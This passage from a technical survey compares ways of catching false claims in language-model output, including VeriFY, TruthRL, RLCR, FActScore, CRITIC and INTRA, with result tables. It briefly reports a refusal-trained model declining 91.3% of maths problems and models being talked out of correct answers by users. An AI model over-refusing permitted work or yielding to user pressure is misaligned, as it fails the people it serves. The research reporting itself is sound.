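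Altinisik and colleagues try to teach the checking procedure itself. Their method, VeriFY, builds a written example, or trace, from each training question in five stages:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A stronger model writes a question that approaches the same fact differently, for instance by rephrasing it or asking about something it implies.
3. The first model answers this new question without seeing its earlier answer.
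4. It answers the original question again, with the new question and answer in view.
5. A stronger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the trace ends with the answer, and otherwise with an abstention.

Training on such traces carries an obvious risk. A model normally learns by raising the probability of every token in its training text, so a trace that contains a false birthday would teach that birthday. VeriFY avoids this with loss masking. The training loss is the sum of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token in context. Masking leaves the tokens of false answers out of the sum but keeps them in the context:

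loss = − Σ (over stages without false answers) Σ (over tokens in the stage) log *p*(token | everything before it)

Suppose the three answers in a trace are 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all false. Under "minimal masking", the dates stay in the model's input, but the model is not trained to produce them. It is trained to write the checking question, the verdict that the answers disagree and the abstention. "Span masking" excludes everything up to the last false answer from training, so the model would not learn from the checking question either.

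The results below are for TriviaQA, the question set used in training. Correct and wrong answers are percentages of all questions. The scores are calculated from these percentages, first with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and then with a penalty of 3.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: correct, wrong | Score | Llama-3.1-8B: correct, wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0, 22.0 | 55, 11 | 79.9, 14.8 | 65, 36 |
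| Refusal training | 64.3, 6.9 | 57, 44 | 70.2, 9.5 | 61, 42 |
| Self-consistency, no training | 74.0, 11.3 | 63, 40 | 58.4, 2.1 | 56, 52 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5, 6.6 | 64, 51 | 73.8, 10.4 | 63, 43 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3, 9.7 | 65, 45 | 75.0, 10.1 | 65, 45 |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7, 10.0 | 65, 45 | 75.8, 9.7 | 66, 47 |

For Gemma, VeriFY with minimal masking removed more than half of the wrong answers and lost 2.7 points of correct ones. Refusal training removed somewhat more wrong answers but lost 12.7 points of correct ones. VeriFY's advantage over self-consistency, the sampling check described earlier, is much smaller. For Llama, self-consistency does better at a penalty of 3 because it left hardly any wrong answers. Altinisik and colleagues rank VeriFY first for both models by a measure that balances precision against the share of known answers retained. That measure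 suits a system where a lost answer matters about as much as an error.

Masking helped Llama on both counts, but its effect on Gemma is harder to interpret. Without masking, Gemma gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. The unmasked traces seem to have made it more cautious, which is preferable when errors do serious harm. If they had mainly taught it falsehoods, we would expect more wrong answers.

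VeriFY uses no reference answers and no second model at inference, but its training used both. The 87,622 training questions came with reference answers. Gemma-3-27B wrote the checking questions and consistency verdicts, and together with GPT-OSS-120B it judged the answers to the checking questions. The finished model is closed-book, but outside information about which answers were right shaped its weights. VeriFY therefore does not contradict the principle that a model cannot learn about the world by rereading its own draft.

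The choice of training traces also limits which errors VeriFY can catch. Altinisik and colleagues kept only traces in which a correct first answer was judged consistent or a wrong first answer was judged inconsistent. They discarded every case where the model repeated the same false answer, so the training data contains no example of the model rejecting a falsehood it had learned.

The model also learns to withhold answers on new questions, though the results are weaker. On HotpotQA, minimal masking raised Gemma-2-9B's precision from 44.2% to 56.0%, about the same as with self-consistency (55.9%). Training on traces from another model family did not work. When Gemma-2-9B learned from Qwen2.5-7B's traces, it almost never abstained, and its precision on TriviaQA was 79.9%, little better than the original 77.8%. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that model families represent uncertainty differently.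 Whatever the cause, a developer would have to build new traces for each family.

### Rewards for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, and a scoring rule gives each a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded answers more likely, without anyone having to write out how to check a fact.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, the algorithm samples a group of responses and compares each reward with the group's average. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is −0.5, so training favours the abstention. If both responses received −1, neither reward would differ from the average and the model would learn nothing from them. If the group instead consists of one correct answer and one abstention, the average is 0.5, so training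 discourages abstaining.

The table gives closed-book results averaged over four question sets, one of which supplied the training questions. Each cell shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1, 53.1 | 22.7, 61.4 |
| Supervised training on reference answers | 24.8, 75.2 | 21.3, 78.7 |
| Refusal training (R-Tuning) | 19.9, 33.5 | 9.8, 11.3 |
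| Reward without credit for abstaining | 36.7, 63.3 | 28.6, 70.6 |
| TruthRL | 31.0, 20.5 | 18.6, 12.9 |

Teaching the models reference answers they did not know made them guess on every question, and even reduced their accuracy. TruthRL removed more than half of Llama's wrong answers and nearly 80% of Qwen's. Llama lost very few correct answers, but Qwen lost almost a fifth. (The reduction from 43.5% to 19.4% in the paper's abstract is for a model with retrieved documents in its prompt.)

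The trained models still guess too often on the hardest questions. On MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts, Llama gave 8.2% correct and 16.0% wrong answers, so it would have scored higher by declining all the questions.

TruthRL's rewards amount to a confidence target of 50%. Changing the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.5 lowers the target to 25%, and changing it to 0.5 raises it to 75%. Wei and colleagues tried all three rewards with retrieved documents and preferred 0, because the model trained with it had the widest margin of correct answers over wrong ones. That measure subtracts one point for each wrong answer. If it subtracted three, the models trained with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 would score about −23, −2 and 3 per 100 questions, and the one that abstains most would be best. The right reward therefore depends on how much harm an error does in use, and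 a developer has to choose it before training begins.

### Rewards for honest confidence

A model trained to state its confidence leaves that decision open until later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduce RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*², which is highest when *q* equals *p*. At 60%, for example, an honest statement earns 0.36 on average and a claim of certainty only 0.20.

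When the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward simplifies to *p*², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some scoring rules lack this property. Under the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence. Adding the point for correctness removes that incentive. The incentive would remain if the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, because an honest 50% guess would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberate error would earn 0.

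Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs, so the training was not closed-book. They tested it on six other sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The AUROC of its stated confidence averaged 0.68 across the six, compared with 0.54 for the base model and 0.50 after ordinary reinforcement learning for correctness. Stated confidence is usually a weak signal, but this training made it usable. The model was still poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on the six sets. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

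*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training is limited because the model learns only from the confidence values it produces. If it almost always states 90% or more, training has few chances to reward it for stating 30% when that is accurate.

### A separate stage or a trained habit

A separate stage runs on every draft, but a model trained to withhold answers may fail to do so on unfamiliar prompts, or may do so where nobody wants it to. Wei and colleagues used factual questions to train a Llama model to refuse. The model then declined 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and its accuracy there fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. TruthRL did not have this side effect, and its accuracy was 84.6%. A developer who relies on trained withholding has to test it on every kind of question the system will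 receive.

A separate stage is also easier to inspect and adjust. It can record each claim, the question that tested it, the new answer and the verdict, and a developer can change its threshold quickly. VeriFY's trace provides a similar record in the model's own output, but the first answer remains in context and may bias the later stages toward it. A model trained with TruthRL produces only an answer or an abstention, and making it stricter requires retraining.

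Whether training takes less computation overall than checking each answer depends on how many questions the system answers. A single round of Huang and colleagues' self-correction takes three model calls instead of one, and sampling methods can take ten or more. Training does most of the computation in advance. VeriFY runs five stages for each of its 87,622 questions, producing about 440,000 short outputs before training begins, and a new base model may require the work again. The trained model can also use more computation per answer. RLCR used an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA answer, compared with 92 after ordinary reinforcement learning, because it writes out an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, it used 113 tokens and was still much better calibrated than the ordinary model.

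In a rare direct comparison, Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers, each as large as the generator, to judge the ordinary model's answers. On mathematics, which both had trained on, the classifiers ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. For the models trained on HotpotQA, RLCR did better on the six new question sets, with 0.68 against the classifiers' 0.58 and 0.60. One possible reason is that a model judging its own answer can draw on the internal state that produced it, which a separate classifier does not have access to.

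Users can also talk a model out of a correct answer. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that accuracy dropped when a user challenged the model's answers. A habit learned in training has to work in the same conversation as the challenge. The VeriFY, TruthRL and RLCR experiments used single questions, so they do not show how well such a habit would hold up. A separate stage can judge the claim on its own, without seeing that the user would prefer another answer. It has to check later replies too, because the model may make the false claim only after the user challenges it.

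The two approaches can be combined. A model trained as in RLCR could output its confidence in each answer, and a separate program could withhold answers below a threshold, set higher for drug doses than for film trivia. The combined gain will be smaller than the sum of the separate gains, because a model that has learned to decline its weakest guesses leaves fewer easy errors for the verifier to catch.

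## How this differs from checking against retrieved sources

A closed-book verifier questions the model again and checks whether its new answers agree with the original claim. A retrieval-grounded verifier checks whether documents fetched from outside the model support the claim. Neither directly tests whether the claim is true. The closed-book result depends on the model's weights, the prompt and random sampling. The retrieval-grounded result also depends on what the search returned, so the same claim can fail one day and pass the next because someone edited a web page.

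The difference matters most when a claim fails. In a closed-book check, failure means that the model is uncertain or now gives another answer, so it is evidence about the model. A claim can fail a retrieval check because a document contradicts it or because no document supports it. A contradicting document often contains the correct fact, so the system can correct the claim, which it can seldom do after a closed-book failure. Missing support is weaker evidence against the claim, because the fact may be on a page that the search did not return.

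| | Closed-book verifier | Retrieval-grounded verifier |
|---|---|---|
| A pass means | The model repeats the answer or rates the claim as likely | A fetched document supports the claim |
| A failure means | The model is uncertain or gives another answer | A document contradicts the claim, or none supports it |
| A reader can inspect | The questions, the repeated answers and any confidence scores | The passage and where it came from |
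| False claims pass when | The model has learned the falsehood or makes the same guess twice | The source is wrong or outdated, or the judging model misreads it |
| True claims fail when | The model never learned the fact or cannot recall it | The search misses the right page, or no such page exists |

### Checking biographies against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, built a widely used pipeline for checking long texts. Applied to a biography, it has three steps:

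1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 each on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single verdict per sentence would be too coarse.
2. A retriever, a program that searches a collection of texts, finds related passages in Wikipedia.
3. A language model reads the passages and the claim and answers "True or False?"

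The score for one biography is

*f* = number of claims the source supports / number of claims in the biography

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f* over the biographies it agrees to write. The score therefore measures precision and ignores coverage.

Min and colleagues deliberately define support relative to a source that users trust, and do not claim to measure truth. They assume that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Wikipedia is fairly consistent, but not perfectly so. One of its tables credited the film *Kick* with one award for a debut director, while the text credited it with several.

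Human raters applied this standard to biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine, 71.5%. The researchers also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. For 13 of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. For another seven, someone had to read the whole page to reject the claim, often because the page left out something it should have mentioned if the claim were true. The rest included opinions copied from Wikipedia and three mistakes by the raters. A system that treated all 30 claims as proven false would be wrong about many of them.

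A citation alone is little evidence that a sentence is supported. PerplexityAI attached one to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. The advantage of retrieval is that a reader can compare the claim with the retrieved passage, but this helps only if someone does it.

Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues also tested automatic judges, some of which had no documents to consult. Their results directly compare closed-book and retrieval-grounded checking on the same claims. The table shows the percentage of claims each judge accepted.

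| Judge | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's | PerplexityAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| ChatGPT, no documents | 82.1 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| ChatGPT, with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Llama 7B, no documents | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 7B, with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Llama 7B, with passages and a second test | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |

Without documents, ChatGPT accepted about 90% of the claims in its own biographies. Even if that included every supported claim, it accepted at least about three quarters of the unsupported ones. With passages, the same calculation gives a minimum of about one sixth. Llama's scores without documents seem reasonably accurate for the first two sets of biographies, but only about as accurate as random guessing would have been. Llama also gave PerplexityAI the lowest score of the three, although the human raters had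 given it the highest.

These closed-book judges are a weak example of the method because they are models from 2023 and each answered a yes-or-no question that contained the claim, which encourages agreement. The experiment shows how much documents can help such a judge, but not how much they would help a verifier that uses open questions or repeated sampling.

The second test in the last row hides each token of the claim and measures how well a model that draws on stored text predicts that token. Requiring claims to pass both tests brought the totals for InstructGPT and ChatGPT within 1.4 points of the human scores, but a total can be right even when individual verdicts are wrong, because false passes and false alarms cancel out. As a judge, ChatGPT was better than Llama on individual claims, even where its totals were further off. A verifier stage needs correct individual verdicts, so its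 developer should not choose a judge by totals.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses the same method but searches the web. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it uses GPT-3.5 as its language model and gets Google results through a service called Serper. Searching the web lets SAFE check claims about recent events and subjects that Wikipedia omits, but its verdicts depend on what Google returns.

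The choice of source may matter more for claims that fail the check than for claims that pass. *FactAlign* (2024) ran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google to save money. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. The lower correlation is consistent with some claims failing only because one source lacks a page that the other has.

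### Four claims under both checks

Suppose a draft states that Albert Einstein was born on 14 March. A closed-book verifier passes the claim because the model gives the same date every time. A retrieval-grounded verifier also passes it and supplies a page to cite. The search is hardly worth running unless the reader wants a source, because it takes extra time and adds a small risk that an irrelevant passage leads the verifier to the wrong verdict.

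A closed-book verifier can withhold a true claim because it is obscure, such as the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the Romanian newspaper *Românul*. A small model asked where Arbore worked will probably name a different newspaper each time, so the verifier withholds the claim. A retrieval-grounded verifier can confirm it, but can also miss the evidence. Min and colleagues' human raters wrongly marked the claim as unsupported because Wikipedia mentions this on the newspaper's page but not on Arbore's. Another search could correct their mistake, but asking the model more questions could not supply a fact it never learned.

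When a fact has changed since training ended, a closed-book verifier can reject the true claim and accept the outdated one. A model trained before July 2026 will reject the claim that Andy Burnham is the British prime minister and accept the claim that Keir Starmer is. A search can find the change if the verifier checks the dates of its sources. Thousands of older pages support the claim about Starmer, and a verifier that looks only for a supporting sentence will accept it.

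The fourth claim gives the wrong period for returning goods, an error that many websites repeat. The closed-book verifier passes it because the model has learned the same error. A verifier that searches the open web may well pass it too, since the search can return the same websites the model learned it from. Retrieval catches the error only if the system consults a more reliable source, such as the text of the law. Even when retrieval misses the error, a reader can see that the claim came from a shopping blog, while the closed-book record would show only that the model had given the same answer several times.

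### Self-critique with and without a search engine

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) runs checks with and without retrieved sources in one system. A model answers a question step by step, then writes search queries to test its answer. For each query, a tool returns up to 400 characters from the top Google result. The model uses this text to criticise and revise the answer, for up to three rounds. The version without tools uses the same prompt, but the model has to write the "evidence" itself.

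The table gives average F1 scores on three sets of 500 questions. F1 gives partial credit for answers that share words with the reference answer. The averages are calculated from the published results.

| Procedure | Text-Davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, no search | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Critique without search | 59.7 | 64.4 |
| Majority vote over ten answers, no search | 60.2 | 64.6 |
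| Search while answering (ReAct) | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Critique with search | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| Critique with search, for wrong answers only | 70.0 | 74.5 |

Critique with search raised the scores by 5.6 and 7.7 points. Without search, the changes were −0.03 and 2.33 points, and for ChatGPT a majority vote did just as well. Gou and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable at verifying their own answers. Because their scoring, like that of Huang and colleagues, gives no credit for withholding an answer, their results support only the narrower conclusion that critique without new evidence seldom leads to a better answer.

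Search did not solve the problem of detecting wrong answers either. In the last row, the system uses an answer key to choose which answers to revise, and this adds almost five points for each model. Even with evidence from Google, the models apparently changed some answers they should have left alone.

The order of the steps also mattered. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching, did worse than answering from memory first and then checking. On TriviaQA, ReAct lowered ChatGPT's score from 79.2 to 69.8. Search results can lead a model away from an answer it would have gotten right from memory.

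### Eighteen methods on nine datasets

In the most extensive comparison, published in March 2026, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested 18 methods with three small open models on 52,668 atomic claims. They used another language model to filter out claims that made no sense without their context. Their task is broader than checking a model's own draft, because the claims came from people and templates as well as from several language models. They left out methods that compare repeated answers, such as semantic entropy, because an isolated claim does not come with the question that produced it.

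In the simplest method, the model sees ten solved examples, gives a short explanation and labels the claim true or false. The retrieval-grounded version adds five snippets from a Google search. INTRA reads the model's activations instead of its words. It extends the simple probe, which usually reads a single layer, in four steps:

1. In each layer of the middle third of the network (layers 11 to 22 in Llama 3.1 8B), INTRA takes a weighted average of the hidden states of the claim's tokens. Training determines which tokens receive more weight.
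2. A linear probe converts the average for layer *l* into a probability *p*(*l*) that the claim is true.
3. A function *q* rescales these probabilities so that scores from different layers are comparable.
4. A regression combines them into one score, *b* + Σ β(*l*) · *q*(*p*(*l*)), where training sets the weights β(*l*) and the constant *b*.

Combining layers improved the ranking. With Llama, the average AUROC was 0.744 for layer 16 alone, 0.763 for all layers together, and 0.777 for layers 11 to 22.

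| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| INTRA | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Asking with five search snippets | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

INTRA matches the retrieval-grounded method on Llama but scores 0.054 lower on Ministral and 0.070 lower on Phi-4-mini. Three other trained classifiers also beat INTRA on Phi-4-mini, the best of them scoring 0.733. On average, INTRA scores 0.013 higher than simply asking the model, and most of that lead comes from Llama.

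The paper also reports that INTRA beats retrieval by three points on PR-AUC, but this lead holds only for Llama, where the scores are 0.731 and 0.701. Averaged over the three models, they are 0.690 and 0.689. PR-AUC is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of flagged claims that are false, against the share of false claims caught. It also depends on how many claims in a dataset are false, which makes an average over datasets hard to interpret. For example, one method that was close to guessing scored about 0.75 on PopQA and 0.23 on WildHallucinations.

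Results for each dataset give a better idea of when search is useful. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is for GPT-4.1, a much larger model that worked without search.

| Claims | Asking | INTRA | Asking with search | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's short answers, many on obscure subjects (PopQA) | 0.728 | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.847 |
| Claims from Llama's long answers on little-known topics (WildHallucinations) | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.710 | 0.818 |
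| Real-world claims that people have checked (AVeriTeC) | 0.629 | 0.667 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| Fact-checked claims in 25 languages (X-Fact) | 0.519 | 0.571 | 0.733 | 0.628 |
| Mistral's claims about popular subjects (UHead) | 0.728 | 0.664 | 0.727 | 0.870 |
| GPT-3's general statements (Common Claims) | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.733 | 0.803 |
| Cities and their countries (Cities) | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
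| Facts about companies (Companies) | 0.895 | 0.930 | 0.890 | 0.923 |
| True and altered facts (CounterFact) | 0.754 | 0.791 | 0.743 | 0.908 |

For Llama, search helped only on AVeriTeC and X-Fact. On the other seven sets, it made no difference or lowered the score slightly. AVeriTeC and X-Fact consist of claims that people circulated and others checked, so a search may sometimes have returned a published verdict. On X-Fact, asking without search was also at a disadvantage because models often declined to judge claims in languages other than English, in up to 58% of cases.

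Search did not help Llama on PopQA, but it raised Ministral's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 and Phi-4-mini's from 0.63 to 0.78. Llama's result may be partly because it wrote the claims in that dataset, but the experiment does not separate this from other differences between the models.

INTRA does best relative to the other methods on PopQA, which supplied its training data. The training and test portions shared no subjects or question templates but contained the same kind of claim. With PopQA excluded from the averages, INTRA's average on Llama falls to 0.762 and the retrieval-grounded average rises to 0.783.

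GPT-4.1 without search averaged 0.840 and beat Llama with search on every dataset except X-Fact. This reflects GPT-4.1's larger size and the greater knowledge in its weights, so it does not show that search is unnecessary. A comparison of GPT-4.1 with and without search would test that, but it is missing.

Speed is a clearer advantage for INTRA. With Ministral on one graphics processor, it took 56 milliseconds per claim, compared with 250 for asking the model and 950 for asking it with search. A service that checks millions of claims might accept a somewhat lower AUROC in exchange for that speed, if it has access to the model's activations.

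### The comparison with PerplexityAI

A model with a closed-book verifier has scored higher than a search-based system on biographies, but its biographies contained far fewer claims. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, Llama 65B with the factor-and-revise form of Chain-of-Verification had a FActScore of 71.4, compared with 61.6 for PerplexityAI. Llama's biographies contained 12.3 claims on average and PerplexityAI's 40.8, so PerplexityAI gave about 25 supported claims per biography and Llama about nine.

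Chain-of-Verification's lead over PerplexityAI is also doubtful. Both scores came from the automatic judge that combines Llama 7B with passages and a second test. Min and colleagues' human raters gave PerplexityAI 71.5, almost ten points more than this judge did. Nobody reports human ratings for the Chain-of-Verification biographies. If the judge was as accurate for these biographies as for those by InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which also worked without search, the two systems were about equally precise.

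PerplexityAI did better on very rare facts even by the automatic score, as expected when the weights lack the fact. In the human ratings, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. Search reduced this drop but didn't eliminate it, since PerplexityAI's score still fell by half.

The result is still impressive for a 2023 model working without documents. It supports using a closed-book verifier for short texts about well-known subjects, but not in place of search when the subject is obscure.

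### When "self-verification" includes the answer

The name of a method does not always show which kind of check it performs. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (Kumar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) reports that "self-verification" reached about 90% accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The verifier's prompt contains the question, the model's answer, documents from a database and the correct answer from the dataset, so the model only has to compare its answer with the correct one.

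Their "self-consistency" also uses the reference answer. The model gives nine answers, and a program compares each with the reference answer and takes a majority vote. The closed-book method of that name would compare the nine answers with one another.

Giving the verifier a reference answer can be useful for grading a model, but a deployed system has no answer key, so the results don't show how well a verifier stage would work. Readers who see a high self-verification score should check what the verifier's prompt contained. The test was closed-book if the prompt contained only the question and the model's own text, retrieval-grounded if it included fetched passages, and an evaluation if it included the reference answer.

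### Searching only when in doubt

A system with access to search can first check an answer without sources and use the result to decide whether to search. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built around Llama 3.1 8B. The model first answers from memory. The system then splits the answer into claims, checks whether they meet the conditions in the question and scores how reliable they seem. If the score reaches a threshold, such as 70, the system gives the user the answer without searching.

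Otherwise, the system searches trusted sources on the subject, such as medical or legal databases, and searches the open web only if those sources do not produce a verified answer. It discards irrelevant documents, writes a new answer and checks each claim against the remaining documents. If both searches fail, it returns an apology instead of an answer.

A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the system's answers with those that Llama gave from memory alone.

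| Questions | System preferred | Tie | Memory alone preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held a position at a given time (TimeQA) | 72 | 10 | 4 |
| Global statistics (MMLU) | 39 | 8 | 3 |
| Current events and false premises (FreshQA) | 97 | 37 | 16 |
| Common myths (TruthfulQA) | 82 | 56 | 12 |
| General knowledge (HaluEval) | 75 | 45 | 30 |

The system did best on dates and statistics, which a small model is unlikely to have memorised. The table omits 64 TimeQA questions for which the search service had reached its usage limit. On general knowledge, Llama's memory was often good enough, but the system still searched for 80% of the questions. Haque and colleagues did not test a version that always searches, so the value of the internal check is unknown. The judge's preferences don't measure accuracy, since it marked some correct denials down for being long-winded.

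Search introduced new errors. One question included the premise that Lionel Messi had won a second World Cup. The system found reports of his 2022 win and confirmed the "second" title, although it was his first. The documents were accurate and relevant, but the system did not use them to check the premise.

In the 100-question example, the closed-book verifier passes 54 correct and 12 false answers and doubts the other 34. Suppose that a search on any question leads to a correct answer 80% of the time, a false one 5% of the time and no usable answer 15% of the time. Searching only when the verifier doubts an answer would then produce correct answers to most of those 34 questions, but it would miss the 12 false answers that passed.

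| System | Searches | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book verifier only | 0 | 54 | 12 | 34 | 18 |
| Search when in doubt | 34 | 81.2 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 40 |
| Search for every question | 100 | 80 | 5 | 15 | 65 |

Searching only when the model is uncertain gives slightly more correct answers than searching every time, with about a third of the searches. It also leaves almost three times as many wrong answers, because the model's 12 confident false answers never trigger a search. These are the learned falsehoods and outdated facts for which a search would be most useful. With no penalty for wrong answers, the system that searches only when uncertain scores best of the three, but with a penalty of 3 it scores well below the one that always searches.

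A developer can reduce this problem by making some searches compulsory. However confident the model is, the system should search when a question is about current office-holders, prices or laws, or when a claim could do serious harm if false. For everything else, it can search only when the model is uncertain.

If an answer written after a search fails its check, the system has to identify the cause. In *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Verification*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model to distinguish two errors: the retrieved documents do not help with the question, or they are suitable but the answer departs from them. The system searches again after the first error and writes a new answer from the same documents after the second.
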